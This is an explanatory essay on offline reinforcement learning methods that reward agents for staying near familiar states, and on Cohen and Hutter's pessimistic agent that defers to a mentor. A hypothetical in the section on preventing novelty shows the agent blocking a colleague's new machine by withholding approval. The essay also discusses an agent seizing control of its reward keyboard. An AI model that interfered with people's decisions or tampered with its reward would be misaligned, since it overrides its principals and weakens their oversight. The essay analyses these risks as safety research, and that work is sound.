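# Rewarding AI agents for staying near familiar states: does it make them safe, and what else does it make them want?

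## What does it mean to reward an agent for staying near its training distribution?

A computer program that learns from data tends to be most reliable in situations like those in the data. Several machine learning methods therefore train or constrain such programs to stay near the situations they learned from, or to return there after straying. The most direct method is to reward the program more for being in situations that were more common in some body of past experience. This is appealing as a safety measure partly because nobody has to list in advance what might go wrong.

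### Agents, policies and fixed datasets

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a new state follows. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward.

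*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example. The agent observes part of the patient's state through symptoms and test results, its actions are further tests and treatments, and its reward might be recovery. Reinforcement learning normally proceeds by trial and error, which here would mean trying out a half-trained policy on patients. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning from a fixed dataset, here the treatment histories of real patients, including their physicians' choices. The policy that produced those choices is called the behaviour policy. An agent meant to do better than the physicians must sometimes choose differently, but the records don't include what would have happened if it had.

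The support of a distribution is the set of things to which it gives a probability above zero. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. A cutoff of exactly zero is awkward when data is finite. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as supported only if its frequency in the data exceeds a small threshold. An out-of-distribution state is therefore one that lies outside the support of the training data or is very rare in it, and somebody has to decide what counts as very rare.

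An agent can end up in a state outside its training data without doing anything unusual. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways this can happen. The agent may take an action that isn't in the data. It may start in an unrecorded state by chance, or reach one by chance through ordinary actions. Or something outside it, such as wind or human interference, may push it there. In a hospital, the first might be an untried combination of drugs, the second a patient with a very rare disease, and the third a power cut.

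### The reward and what it favours

A familiarity reward is a reward that rises with the probability of the current state under a reference distribution. The usual form is

r(s) = log p(s)

where s is the state, p(s) is its probability under the reference, and log is the natural logarithm. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, build an agent on this reward and describe it as the negative of surprise. A state with probability 0.9 earns log 0.9, about −0.105. A state with probability 0.1 earns about −2.303. Every further division of the probability by ten costs another 2.303, so a one-in-a-thousand state earns about −6.908. The best possible reward is zero, for a state that was certain to occur, and a state outside the support earns minus infinity. (Fitted models of p often give at least a sliver of probability to everything, which keeps the numbers finite. For continuous quantities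 p is a density, and its logarithm can be positive.)

This reward is higher for an agent that stays in the most common state than for one that visits states in the same proportions as its data. Suppose the world has only the two states above, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that visits them in those proportions receives an average of 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303), or about −0.325 per step, while an agent that never leaves the common state receives −0.105.

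In general, if d is the distribution of states the agent visits, its average reward is −H(d) − KL(d‖p). The entropy H(d) measures how spread out the agent's visits are, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(d‖p) measures how far they depart from the reference distribution p. The agent can raise its average reward by lowering either one, so the reward favours visiting a narrower range of states as well as matching the reference.

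Designers would more likely add familiarity to a task reward than use it alone. The combined reward would be r_task(s) + λ log p(s), where λ sets how much familiarity counts relative to the task. Moving from the common state to the rare one in the example lowers the familiarity term by 2.197λ for each step spent there, so the agent should move only if it gains more than that in task reward. Murphy describes a similar method, MOPO, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty in the agent's model of its environment from the task reward. MOPO penalizes that uncertainty directly, while a familiarity reward uses the rarity of a state as a proxy for it.

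### Three choices behind one formula

The formula doesn't specify where p comes from, what it scores or when it applies. Agents that differ on these points can behave very differently, even though "it prefers what it knows" loosely describes them all.

An agent's familiarity with a state can be measured against a fixed or a running reference. A fixed reference is the original training data, which never changes. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) estimate how densely the training data cover each combination of state and action, and treat any combination above a chosen density as in-distribution. A running reference is the agent's own growing experience. Berseth and colleagues refit their distribution after every step to the states seen so far in the current episode, and reward the agent with the log-probability of each new state under that distribution.

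Their example is a robot standing outdoors in changing weather. To build a shelter, it must pass through states it has not seen before, which lowers its reward at first. But conditions inside the shelter change little, so the model soon assigns them high probability, and the robot earns more total reward over a long episode. If the reference were fixed and drawn from outdoor data, the inside of the shelter would always count as unfamiliar. With a running reference, an action changes both the state and what will count as familiar later.

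A running reference also discourages exploration. Much earlier work trained agents without a task reward by rewarding novelty, and Berseth and colleagues present their method as the opposite. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes a method for producing exploratory behaviour that leaves out a term approximating the log-probability of a state under the agent's stored experience. Including the term would amount to minimising the entropy of the states visited, which can often hinder exploration.

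A method can score how usual the agent's action is in the current state, or how usual the state itself is. Much of offline reinforcement learning scores actions. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, require the learned policy to use only actions that the behaviour policy had some probability of taking in the same state. This is looser than requiring the two policies to be close. In Murphy's example, the behaviour policy acts uniformly at random. An agent kept close to that policy must also act more or less at random, but an agent limited only to actions the policy might take can always choose the best one.

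An action score doesn't measure how familiar the state itself is. Suppose a flood reaches a hospital ward. An action score ranks the available actions by how usual they are in flooded wards, so the flood itself doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If the data contain no flooded wards, there is no basis for the ranking, and Ni and colleagues define the set of supported actions in an unobserved state as empty. A state score penalizes the agent at every step until the water is gone, regardless of who or what let it in.

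Scoring the state and action together is not enough either, because a familiar step can lead somewhere unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues describe a case where two actions both look acceptable now, but one leads inevitably to rare states. To address this, they score each step by the rarest combination of state and action that the agent will still have to pass through, assuming it chooses well from then on.

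**Shaping in training or a goal in deployment.** Some methods use familiarity only during training. Mao and colleagues add random noise to states from the dataset and train the policy to choose actions that lead from the disturbed states back to well-covered ones, a technique called state correction. After training, the policy doesn't need to measure how familiar a state is. Kang and colleagues use familiarity as a limit in deployment. Their controller pursues its task but discards options that would take it too far from the data. For the agents of Berseth and colleagues, familiarity is the objective. Their policy receives the current parameters of the fitted distribution as an input at every step, so its actions depend on what has become familiar by then.

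An agent with a habit of steering back towards its training data can correct for disturbances like those it met in training. If familiarity is the agent's goal, it can also plan to reach familiar states by any means it finds, including ones nobody thought of in training. The distinction is not sharp, because every reward is also a training signal, and whether a policy trained on a reward ends up planning for it presumably depends on how capable the agent is.

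### Two reasons for wanting familiarity

The usual reason is that learned models make the fewest errors where they had data. Levine and colleagues show how errors can grow elsewhere. Suppose an expert labels the right action for every state in a dataset, and a policy learns to copy the expert with an error rate of ε on states drawn from that dataset. Over a task of H steps, the best available bound on the expected number of mistakes is a constant plus H²ε. If the expert also labels the states that the learned policy itself visits, the bound falls to a constant plus Hε. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the bounds are 100 mistakes and one mistake, ignoring the constants. Both are worst-case figures. The first is higher because a single mistake can take the policy into states it never trained on, where the 1% error rate no longer applies and the policy may keep making mistakes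 until the task ends.

Optimisation makes this worse. An offline agent typically estimates the value of an action, meaning the total future reward it can expect after taking it. These estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the data, and some will be far too high. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick these overestimated actions. An agent learning by trial and error would try the action, get less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but one that learns from a fixed dataset gets no such correction before deployment.

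Even so, familiarity is only a rough guide to reliability. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be inaccurate within its training distribution too. For example, Zhang and colleagues restricted a policy to actions supported by its training data in a simple navigation task, and the agent still got stuck at a wall because its value estimates had a false peak there. Unfamiliar actions also aren't inherently bad. Ni and colleagues argue that actions outside the data merely reflect missing knowledge, which later experience can supply.

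The other reason is that people have already lived with familiar conditions. Human bodies and institutions have survived the ordinary range of temperatures, prices and prescriptions, whereas a condition without precedent has no such record. Berseth and colleagues make a related point when they remark that people build cities, with supplies of water, food, gas and electricity, to shield themselves from surprise. If so, familiar conditions are partly ones that people arranged to suit themselves. The argument is weaker than it may sound, since people have also survived epidemics and wars. Mao and colleagues describe a small technical version of this problem, in which steering an agent back to all familiar states alike can lead to poor behaviour when much of the dataset is mediocre.

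So one reason concerns the agent's knowledge and the other concerns the world, and either can apply without the other. An agent trained on thousands of simulated floods may become fully competent in a flood. The first reason for avoiding floods then disappears, but the second remains because the people in the ward are no better off. If someone repaints the ward an unusual colour, only the first reason applies, since the agent's vision may fail although nobody is in danger. The two reasons also require different reference distributions. The first requires the data that the agent learned from. The second requires a record of the conditions in which people have lived, which a dataset of simulated robots or video games doesn't provide.

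The first question is whether a preference for the familiar could be a general safety property. If so, it would be a conservatism prior, meaning a built-in preference for cautious behaviour that does not depend on knowing the particular hazards. Other candidates for that role include penalties on an agent's impact on the world. The second question is what a capable agent would do to obtain familiar states, and whether the reward would create side incentives, which are reasons to act that its designer never intended.

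## How do present methods bring an agent back to familiar states?

Most offline methods control which actions a policy prefers in recorded states, but not what it does in other states. *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this matters from the first step. Each run of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, starts from a slightly different posture, described by 17 numbers that vary at random. The usual datasets contain up to a million recorded steps but only about a thousand starting postures, so a new run probably begins in a posture that isn't in the data.

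State correction trains the policy for such moments, but its main versions disagree about where the agent should go.

### Matching what usually came next

Zhang and colleagues call their method state deviation correction (SDC). It uses two models learned from the dataset. The dynamics model M predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The transition model U predicts the next state from the current state alone, so it captures what usually followed in the data. Training then repeats four steps:

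1. Take a recorded state s and add noise to get ŝ = s + βε, where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and β is a small constant.
2. Let the policy choose an action in ŝ, and use M to predict where that action leads.
3. Use U to generate the states that would normally have followed s.
4. Adjust the policy so that the predictions from step 2 look more like those from step 3.

Suppose a recording shows a robot leaning forward by 5 degrees and, a moment later, by 3 degrees. SDC might change the starting lean to 6 degrees and train the policy to choose an action that still brings the robot to about 3 degrees.

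The policy must also do its task, so Zhang and colleagues treat the correction as a constraint:

maximise E[Q(s, a)] subject to E[MMD(M(·|ŝ, π(·|ŝ)), U(·|s))] ≤ η

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, π is the policy, and η is a tolerance, set at 0.05. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two collections of points are. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for two identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within one collection, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average similarity between them. With one point in each collection, this is 2 − 2k, where k is the similarity between the two points, so it is 0 if they coincide and almost 2 if they are far apart. SDC compares four predicted states with four from U.

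The noise has to be large enough that the policy is trained on unfamiliar states, but small enough that the policy can still get from ŝ to somewhere near its target, the normal successor of s.

SDC relies on predicting the next state, which is difficult when states have many dimensions. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that prediction with a method called out-of-sample state recovery (OSR). It uses an inverse dynamics model, which takes a state and its successor and estimates which action connects them. OSR uses this model to estimate which action would lead from the disturbed state ŝ to a recorded successor s′, and trains the policy to choose the same action. The regulariser, meaning the extra term in the training objective, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

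KL(E[I(a|ŝ, s′)] ‖ π(a|ŝ))

where I is the inverse model's distribution over actions and the average runs over the recorded successors of s. Under certain smoothness and positivity assumptions, Jiang, Yao and Tan prove that minimising this term yields the same policy as matching the successors themselves. OSR therefore has the same target as SDC, although it measures the mismatch with a different formula.

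To train the inverse model on disturbed states, OSR adds noise to the starting state of a recorded step but keeps the recorded action and successor. The data doesn't confirm that this action would take the robot from the noisy state ŝ to the successor s′. For tiny disturbances it nearly will, but for larger ones the model may learn the wrong correction.

### Poor states are familiar too

Mao and colleagues object to SDC and OSR because both steer the agent towards whatever usually happened next in the data, good or bad. One common type of dataset contains everything an agent did while it was still learning, including its failures. If a robot usually fell after stumbling in such data, these methods may steer it into a fall when it stumbles again. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the developers of OSR, raises a related complaint about SDC. It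 points out that nobody had shown that returning to recorded states is the best response to a disturbance, since the agent might get more reward by doing something else.

Mao and colleagues' method, SCAS, changes the target distribution to

N\*(s′|s) = exp(αV(s′)) N(s′|s) / Z(s)

where N(s′|s) is how often s′ followed s in the data, V(s′) is the estimated value of s′, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The constant α sets how much value counts. This distribution is the best compromise between high value and closeness to the data, in the sense that it maximises α times the expected value minus KL(N\*‖N).

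Suppose a certain stumble led to a fall in 80% of recorded cases and to an upright posture in the other 20%. Give the fall a value of 0 and the upright posture a value of 1.

| α | Weight of fall | Weight of upright posture | Target probability of fall | Target probability of upright posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 148.4 = 29.7 | 2.6% | 97.4% |

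With α at 0, SCAS has the same target mixture as SDC. With α at 5, as in Mao and colleagues' main results, the target is almost entirely the upright posture. A posture that never followed this stumble in the data has a target probability of zero at every α, however valuable it might be.

In practice, SCAS does not need a model of N. It takes recorded steps from the dataset, disturbs their starting states, and trains the policy to reach the recorded next states anyway, giving more weight to steps that raised the estimated value. In tests with a four-legged robot in a maze, Mao and colleagues found that a fairly large α was crucial, although performance fell again at α = 10. On most tasks, the policy still did well when they removed the ordinary training signal for high value and kept only the correction.

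That last result shows how much the correction now contributes to performing the task. SCAS relies on a value estimate to separate good familiar states from bad ones, so it is not a conservatism prior in the full sense. If the dataset contains some kind of harm that the task reward ignores, nothing in SCAS steers the agent away from it.

### Rewarding density directly

Newer methods steer the agent toward higher data density rather than toward a particular successor state. *CDSA* (2024) estimates the direction in which the logarithm of the data density rises fastest and adds a component to the agent's action that moves it that way. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) trains the policy to maximise the next state's expected log-density under the data alongside its estimated value, a method called density-aware safety perception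 (DASP). Its density term is the familiarity reward log p(s) with a fixed reference, applied one step ahead. A single neural network both predicts the next state and estimates its density.

They argue that matching specific successors is stricter than necessary, because an agent in trouble only has to reach some region that the data covers well. But a plain log-density reward favours the most common states, and in the stumbling example the most common outcome is the fall. DASP therefore clips the density term at a threshold. This is meant to keep the agent where there is enough data without pushing it towards ever more common states. With a probability threshold of 0.1, both outcomes would count as familiar enough, and the value estimate would decide between them.

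### Benchmark scores

The usual benchmark is D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. It scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. Zhang and colleagues compared SDC with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions. SDC includes CQL as a component, so the comparison roughly isolates the effect of the correction. Across 15 datasets for three robots, with four training runs on each, SDC averaged 70.2 and CQL 66.5. The gains varied by dataset. On one HalfCheetah dataset that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, SDC scored 101.3 and CQL 62.4, but on expert data for the two-legged Walker2d, SDC scored 108.3 and CQL 153.9.

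Correction seems to help more when good examples are scarce, at least for some robots. Zhang and colleagues mixed expert data with increasing amounts of random behaviour. When 90% of the HalfCheetah data was random, SDC scored 70.2 and CQL 34.7. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the two were nearly level until the random share reached 90%, when SDC scored 108.5 and CQL 102.2. Walker2d showed no consistent pattern.

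The later methods are harder to rank. Mao and colleagues ran SDC and OSR themselves, with five runs per dataset, and reported averages of 67.5 for SCAS, 59.6 for SDC and 50.6 for OSR over 12 locomotion datasets. Jiang, Yao and Tan had reported 69.2 for OSR on the same 12, which would put it slightly ahead of SCAS. Mao and colleagues used the official OSR code and tuned it for each dataset, so the gap of almost 19 points is hard to explain. Results on the best-known maze tasks were clearer. In the runs by Mao and colleagues, SCAS averaged 68.5, SDC 48.2 and OSR 30.9.

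DASP has the highest published average of these methods, at 89.0 over 15 locomotion datasets, against 76.3 for SCAS in the same comparison. In the mazes, the two were nearly level, at 68.6 and 68.5. RORL, which smooths what the agent learns around recorded states but doesn't explicitly steer it back to them, averaged 85.7 on the locomotion datasets in that comparison. An agent can therefore score well on these benchmarks without a mechanism for returning to the data. Tests that deliberately disturb the agent are better evidence of whether it can recover.

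### What happens after a push

Zhang and colleagues ran a small test on a square map, where an agent had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. Every training path started at or below a height of 0.8, while the test runs started between 0.8 and 0.9. Over five training runs, SDC learned to rejoin the training paths and clearly outperformed CQL and another method that constrains actions. Those two kept taking the usual actions from unfamiliar starting points and failed.

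Jiang, Yao and Tan imitated an external push by making the three simulated robots take 5, 10 or 20 random actions. The robots ran policies trained on a mixture of expert and mediocre data. The table gives average scores over four training runs, without a disturbance and with 20 random actions.

| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62.4 → 42.1 | 101.3 → 83.3 | 94.7 → 91.7 |
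| Walker2d | 98.7 → 52.0 | 105.3 → 95.6 | 114.3 → 110.1 |
| Hopper | 111.0 → 54.4 | 112.9 → 89.2 | 113.1 → 106.1 |

OSR lost at most 6.2% of its score, while CQL lost between about a third and a half, but it isn't clear what kind of disturbance produced these figures. In the same researchers' earlier paper on contextual conservative Q-learning, 15 of the 18 disturbed scores for CQL and SDC are identical to those in the OSR experiment, with matches at all three levels of disturbance. Yet there they described the disturbance as increasing noise in the robot's observations, not as a growing number of random actions. Because of this overlap, the two tables shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Hopper's scores under the largest disturbance are among the few that differ. In the earlier table, CQL scored 74.5 and SDC 74.3, so SDC had no advantage.

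Mao and colleagues ran a separate test in which the noise in the robots' actions had a magnitude of 0.5, compared with 0.001 in the description of the OSR test. SCAS consistently scored higher than SDC, CQL and a method that imitates recorded actions, and its score fell less as the number of disturbed steps grew.

They also tested a larger displacement. They took a dataset of a point-shaped robot moving around a rectangular map, deleted every step that touched one quarter of the map, and then started the robot inside that quarter. SCAS took 22.8 steps on average to get out and scored 571.9, while implicit Q-learning, a strong offline method without state correction, took 37.7 steps and scored 335.0. The correction therefore generalised well beyond the slight noise used in training. However, the robot's goal lay outside the missing quarter, so the task also required leaving it.

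The locomotion tests have the same limitation. Mao and colleagues found that the unfamiliar HalfCheetah states reached by other methods had extremely low value, so a robot that returned to states in the data also returned to where it could earn reward. None of these tests shows what an agent would do if the unfamiliar state were better.

### A reflex in an empty world

These results are evidence that a policy can learn to recover from small disturbances that nobody listed in advance. They are much weaker evidence about how a capable agent that wants familiar states would behave.

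All the main methods here look one step ahead to judge how familiar an action's outcome is. Zhang and colleagues chose this because their dynamics model is most accurate over a single step. SCAS looks further ahead only for task reward. DASP explicitly rewards density, but only in the policy's objective and not in the value estimates, so the agent gets no credit for familiar states it could reach later. Berseth and colleagues describe a robot that builds a shelter, accepting unfamiliar states now in return for familiar ones later. SDC, OSR, SCAS and DASP do not reward this kind of long-term planning.

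Training also covers only slight disturbances. SCAS first rescales most of its datasets so that each feature of the state has a standard deviation of 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. When Mao and colleagues raised the noise to 1, performance dropped sharply on every task they tested. This is unsurprising, because SCAS trains the policy to return to familiar states in one step. A single action can correct a robot that leans a degree too far, but it can't dry out a flooded hospital ward.

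The policy learns a reflex and doesn't plan ways to make its surroundings more familiar. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) describes a related recovery method tested on real robots with cameras, but the results above all come from simulation, where the state is essentially the position and movement of the robot's own body. The simulated robot can only return to familiar states by moving itself. It has no colleagues whose changes it could block and no surroundings it could restore, so we can't tell from these experiments whether an agent with those options would use them.

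## Can an agent avoid disasters nobody specified by avoiding the unprecedented?

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that plans over an unlimited future in almost any kind of environment. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, so this is the strongest formal case that avoiding the unprecedented could serve as a conservatism prior.

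### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from any history of actions. The list may be infinite. The agent gives every model a starting weight above zero, equal to its initial probability that the model is true. After each step, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability of what actually happened under that model, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. The updated weights are called the posterior.

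An ordinary Bayesian agent would choose the policy with the highest value averaged over all the models. Cohen and Hutter's agent does something else:

1. It takes the models with the most posterior weight, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β.
2. It calculates the value of each policy in each of these models, where value means discounted future reward on a scale from 0 to 1.
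3. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

In symbols, it follows

argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M^β} V_ν^π

where M^β is the set of models from step 1 and V_ν^π is the value of policy π in model ν. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic, because it then has to allow for less likely models.

Suppose the agent has three models and a choice between a novel action and a familiar one.

| Model | Posterior weight | Value of novel action | Value of familiar action |
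|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.95, model A doesn't have enough weight by itself, so the set also includes B. The novel action is then worth 0.1 at worst and the familiar one 0.6, so the agent takes the familiar action. With β = 0.85, model A is enough, and the agent takes the novel action, which is worth 0.9. A Bayesian agent that averaged over all three models would also take the novel action, with an expected value of 0.818.

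The rule does not directly depend on whether an action is familiar. If the novel action were worth 0.7 in all three models, the agent would take it at any β. Untried actions tend to score poorly because models that fit the same past can still make very different predictions about them.

### What the mentor adds

An agent this cautious might never discover anything better than what it already does. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent keeps a separate posterior over hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. At each step, it samples one world-model and one mentor-model according to their weights and calculates the value of the mentor's policy in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over whenever every available policy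 has a worst-case value of zero.

In the example with β = 0.95, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6. If the sampled value for the mentor is 0.8, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent has a 10% chance of deferring.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. Both results hold with probability 1 if the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses and actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

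The agent can also do better than the mentor, so it isn't simply an imitator. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

These results describe only what happens in the limit and don't bound how long it takes. If the probability of deferring fell in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, it would go to zero, but the agent would still make an unlimited number of requests. The results also depend heavily on their assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in its general setting, any algorithm must either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate of asking can fall to zero in that setting if the mentor's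 policy comes from a class that is learnable in a standard technical sense.

### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of possible histories that each end with an action. An example might be every history in which a hospital agent has just ordered more than a thousand doses of a drug. Their main safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, has two central assumptions. The first is that the true environment is in the agent's model class, which contains every world-model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory. The second is that a program can check, within related limits, whether the event has happened.

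For such an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Here μ_E is a world-model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is its starting weight. As β approaches one, so does the probability. The mentor may still cause E.

The proof relies on the true model and μ_E making the same predictions until E happens, which keeps the ratio between their weights constant. If the weight of μ_E is greater than 1 − β, the other models don't have enough weight to make up the agent's set, so the set must include μ_E. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose a policy with a positive worst case if there is one, and otherwise defer to the mentor. The remaining risk is that misleading observations push the weight of the true model very low,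 and the weight of μ_E with it. Doob's martingale inequality, a standard result on random processes, limits the probability of this and gives the bound above.

The designers don't need to know about E, because the class already contains a model like μ_E for every event that is simple enough to check. In a forum post, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead" (michaelcohen, 2020). To cover this event, designers would only need an upper limit on how hard it is to compute.

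The guarantee applies to the action that completes an event E, but not automatically to earlier steps towards it. michaelcohen notes that taking an action that will probably cause E later is itself an event, so the theorem can cover it, but only if that event is also simple enough to check.

In the coin example, someone who watches the choices and tests whether they come from a fair coin will eventually become 99% certain that they don't. Reaching that certainty is a first-time event, so if β is high enough for the theorem to apply, the mentor will probably make the choice that brings the observer to 99%, even if the agent's earlier choices produced most of the imbalance.

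### How much pessimism the guarantee needs

The bound can require a β extremely close to one. The table shows the β needed for a 99% guarantee.

| Starting weight of μ_E | β needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.99999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99999999 |

With β = 0.95, even a starting weight of 0.1 gives a guarantee of only 50%.

These starting weights are probably generous. A common choice in theory is to halve a model's weight for every extra bit in the program that runs it. If the check for E adds 100 bits, μ_E starts with about 10⁻³⁰ of the true model's weight. Recognising everyone's death from an agent's raw observations would presumably take many more than 100 bits. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control could raise the true model's weight before the agent starts acting. But the ratio between the two models' weights wouldn't change, so the penalty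 for a complicated event would remain.

Designers also have to set β before they know which events matter. For any β below one, some events will be so complicated that the bound guarantees nothing about them.

A very high β also fills the set with models that predict disaster for no good reason. For example, a model in which all reward stops next New Year's Day fits the past as well as the true model does, because no agent has data from that date yet. If the set contains this model, every policy has a worst-case value of zero when the date arrives, and the agent defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that such deferrals eventually stop, but they don't prove how soon.

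In the forum post, michaelcohen is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe, and adds that it might never become much better than a human. The agent also can't run in practice, because it would have to keep weights for an enormous class of programs and plan against all the likely ones, which he calls "definitely not tractable".

### Not causing novelty and preventing it

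This agent usually favours familiar actions, but it receives no reward for familiar states. It therefore loses no value merely because a flooded hospital ward is unfamiliar. It loses value only if some model in its set predicts low reward. Once it has continued to receive reward during a flood, its posterior excludes the models in which floods end all reward. It then has no reason to drain the ward just to make it familiar again, a side incentive that a familiarity reward might create.

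The agent's incentives before the flood are less clear. Cohen and Hutter also prove, in a corollary titled "Change is useless", that while the theorem's protection holds, causing E is not useful to the agent as a means to anything else. This removes a reason to cause E. But in μ_E, reward is zero after E no matter who caused it, which could give the agent a reason to stop other people from causing it.

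Suppose a colleague wants to install a new kind of machine in the hospital. The agent can ignore the plan or block it by withholding an approval, as it has often done before. If the agent does nothing, the machine has a 50% chance of arriving almost at once. The agent has two models in its set, with these values:

| Model | Posterior weight | Ignore | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is harmless | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
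| All reward stops when the machine arrives | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The worst-case value is 0.3 for ignoring the plan and 0.5 for blocking it, so the pessimistic agent blocks the machine. An agent that averaged over the two models would value ignoring the plan at 0.594 and leave the colleague alone. In this example, pessimism creates an interference incentive, a reason unrelated to the task to stop other people's changes.

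The theorem neither requires this behaviour nor rules it out. If the machine arrives anyway, every action available to the agent completes the event, and the agent satisfies the theorem by deferring. If the agent blocks the machine, the event doesn't happen and the theorem also holds. The mentor offers little protection in the example. If letting the machine in is worth 0.6 to the mentor, and the random margin again lies between 0 and 2, the agent defers only 5% of the time.

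Such interference may itself be unprecedented. If the agent has never blocked a colleague before and is sufficiently pessimistic, it will have a model in which all reward stops once it does. The incentive to interfere therefore mainly favours familiar methods, such as refusing permission. The agent may also have a model in which reward stops if the machine doesn't arrive by Friday, since that fits the past too. Interfering and not interfering would then both look bad, and the agent would be more likely to defer.

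Cohen and Hutter's informal appendix compares the agent with imitation learners and considers whether the agent would seize control of its own reward, but it doesn't discuss preventing other people's changes. If people in Oxford type in the rewards, for example, reward might depend on how satisfied they are in one model, and only on which keys someone presses in another. Taking over the keyboard would be worth a lot in the keyboard model but little in the satisfaction model, so a pessimistic agent with both models in its set would avoid it. The same reasoning should discourage forms of interference that the operators dislike, though not refusals that they routinely accept. Cohen and Hutter ask for more rigour before anyone relies on such reassuring arguments.

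### Harmful precedents and necessary novelties

The theorem protects against an event only until it first happens. After that, the agent receives a positive reward where μ_E predicted zero, so the weight of μ_E falls to zero and never recovers. This happens even if the mentor caused the event, or if the event harmed people in a way that didn't affect the reward. For example, once a physician acting as mentor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs, the theorem no longer rules out the agent prescribing it too. The agent will avoid the combination only if it has learned that the combination lowers its reward. More specific events, such as giving the same drugs to a child, may still be unprecedented, but they take longer to describe and so require a higher β.

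The rule also treats helpful and harmful novelties alike. The first use of a vaccine is as unprecedented as the first use of a poison. At a high enough β, the agent probably lets its mentor decide whether to use the vaccine, which is reasonable if the mentor knows about it and there is time to ask.

In an emergency, however, the agent may not ask the mentor. Suppose a new disease is spreading, and the usual treatment has a worst-case value of 0.05. If the sampled value of the mentor's policy is 0.8 and the margin lies between 0 and 2 as before, the agent has a 37.5% chance of deferring. Otherwise it continues with a treatment that barely works, because 0.05 is still better than zero. So the agent is much less dependable when familiar actions aren't good enough.

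### Approximations

michaelcohen suggests replacing the search over all likely models with an adversary, a program that looks for a simple model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan turn out badly. He later tried to build a practical version with Gaussian processes, a method for estimating an unknown function together with the uncertainty at each point. On the podcast episode Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he calls the work tricky and reports that something in it isn't working.

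Recent methods use much smaller sets of models. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes one that counts a model as plausible if its predictions differ from a central model's by no more than a certain multiple of the estimated uncertainty. The method can learn both the central model and the uncertainty from data, and it starts from cautious policies designed for the worst case. But μ_E makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, then departs from it completely. A set based on ordinary prediction errors may not contain μ_E, so the precedent theorem doesn't automatically apply to these methods.

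Ensembles, which are groups of learned models, have a similar gap. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses an ensemble as a rough posterior and averages over it instead of taking the worst case. According to the paper, the average can never be more pessimistic than the worst case over the same models. But if no model in the ensemble predicts a particular disaster, even the worst case leaves it out.

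Other researchers keep the worst-case rule but change what it covers. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents whose hypotheses can include uncertainty without assigning probabilities to it. These agents choose the policy with the best guaranteed value across the admissible possibilities.

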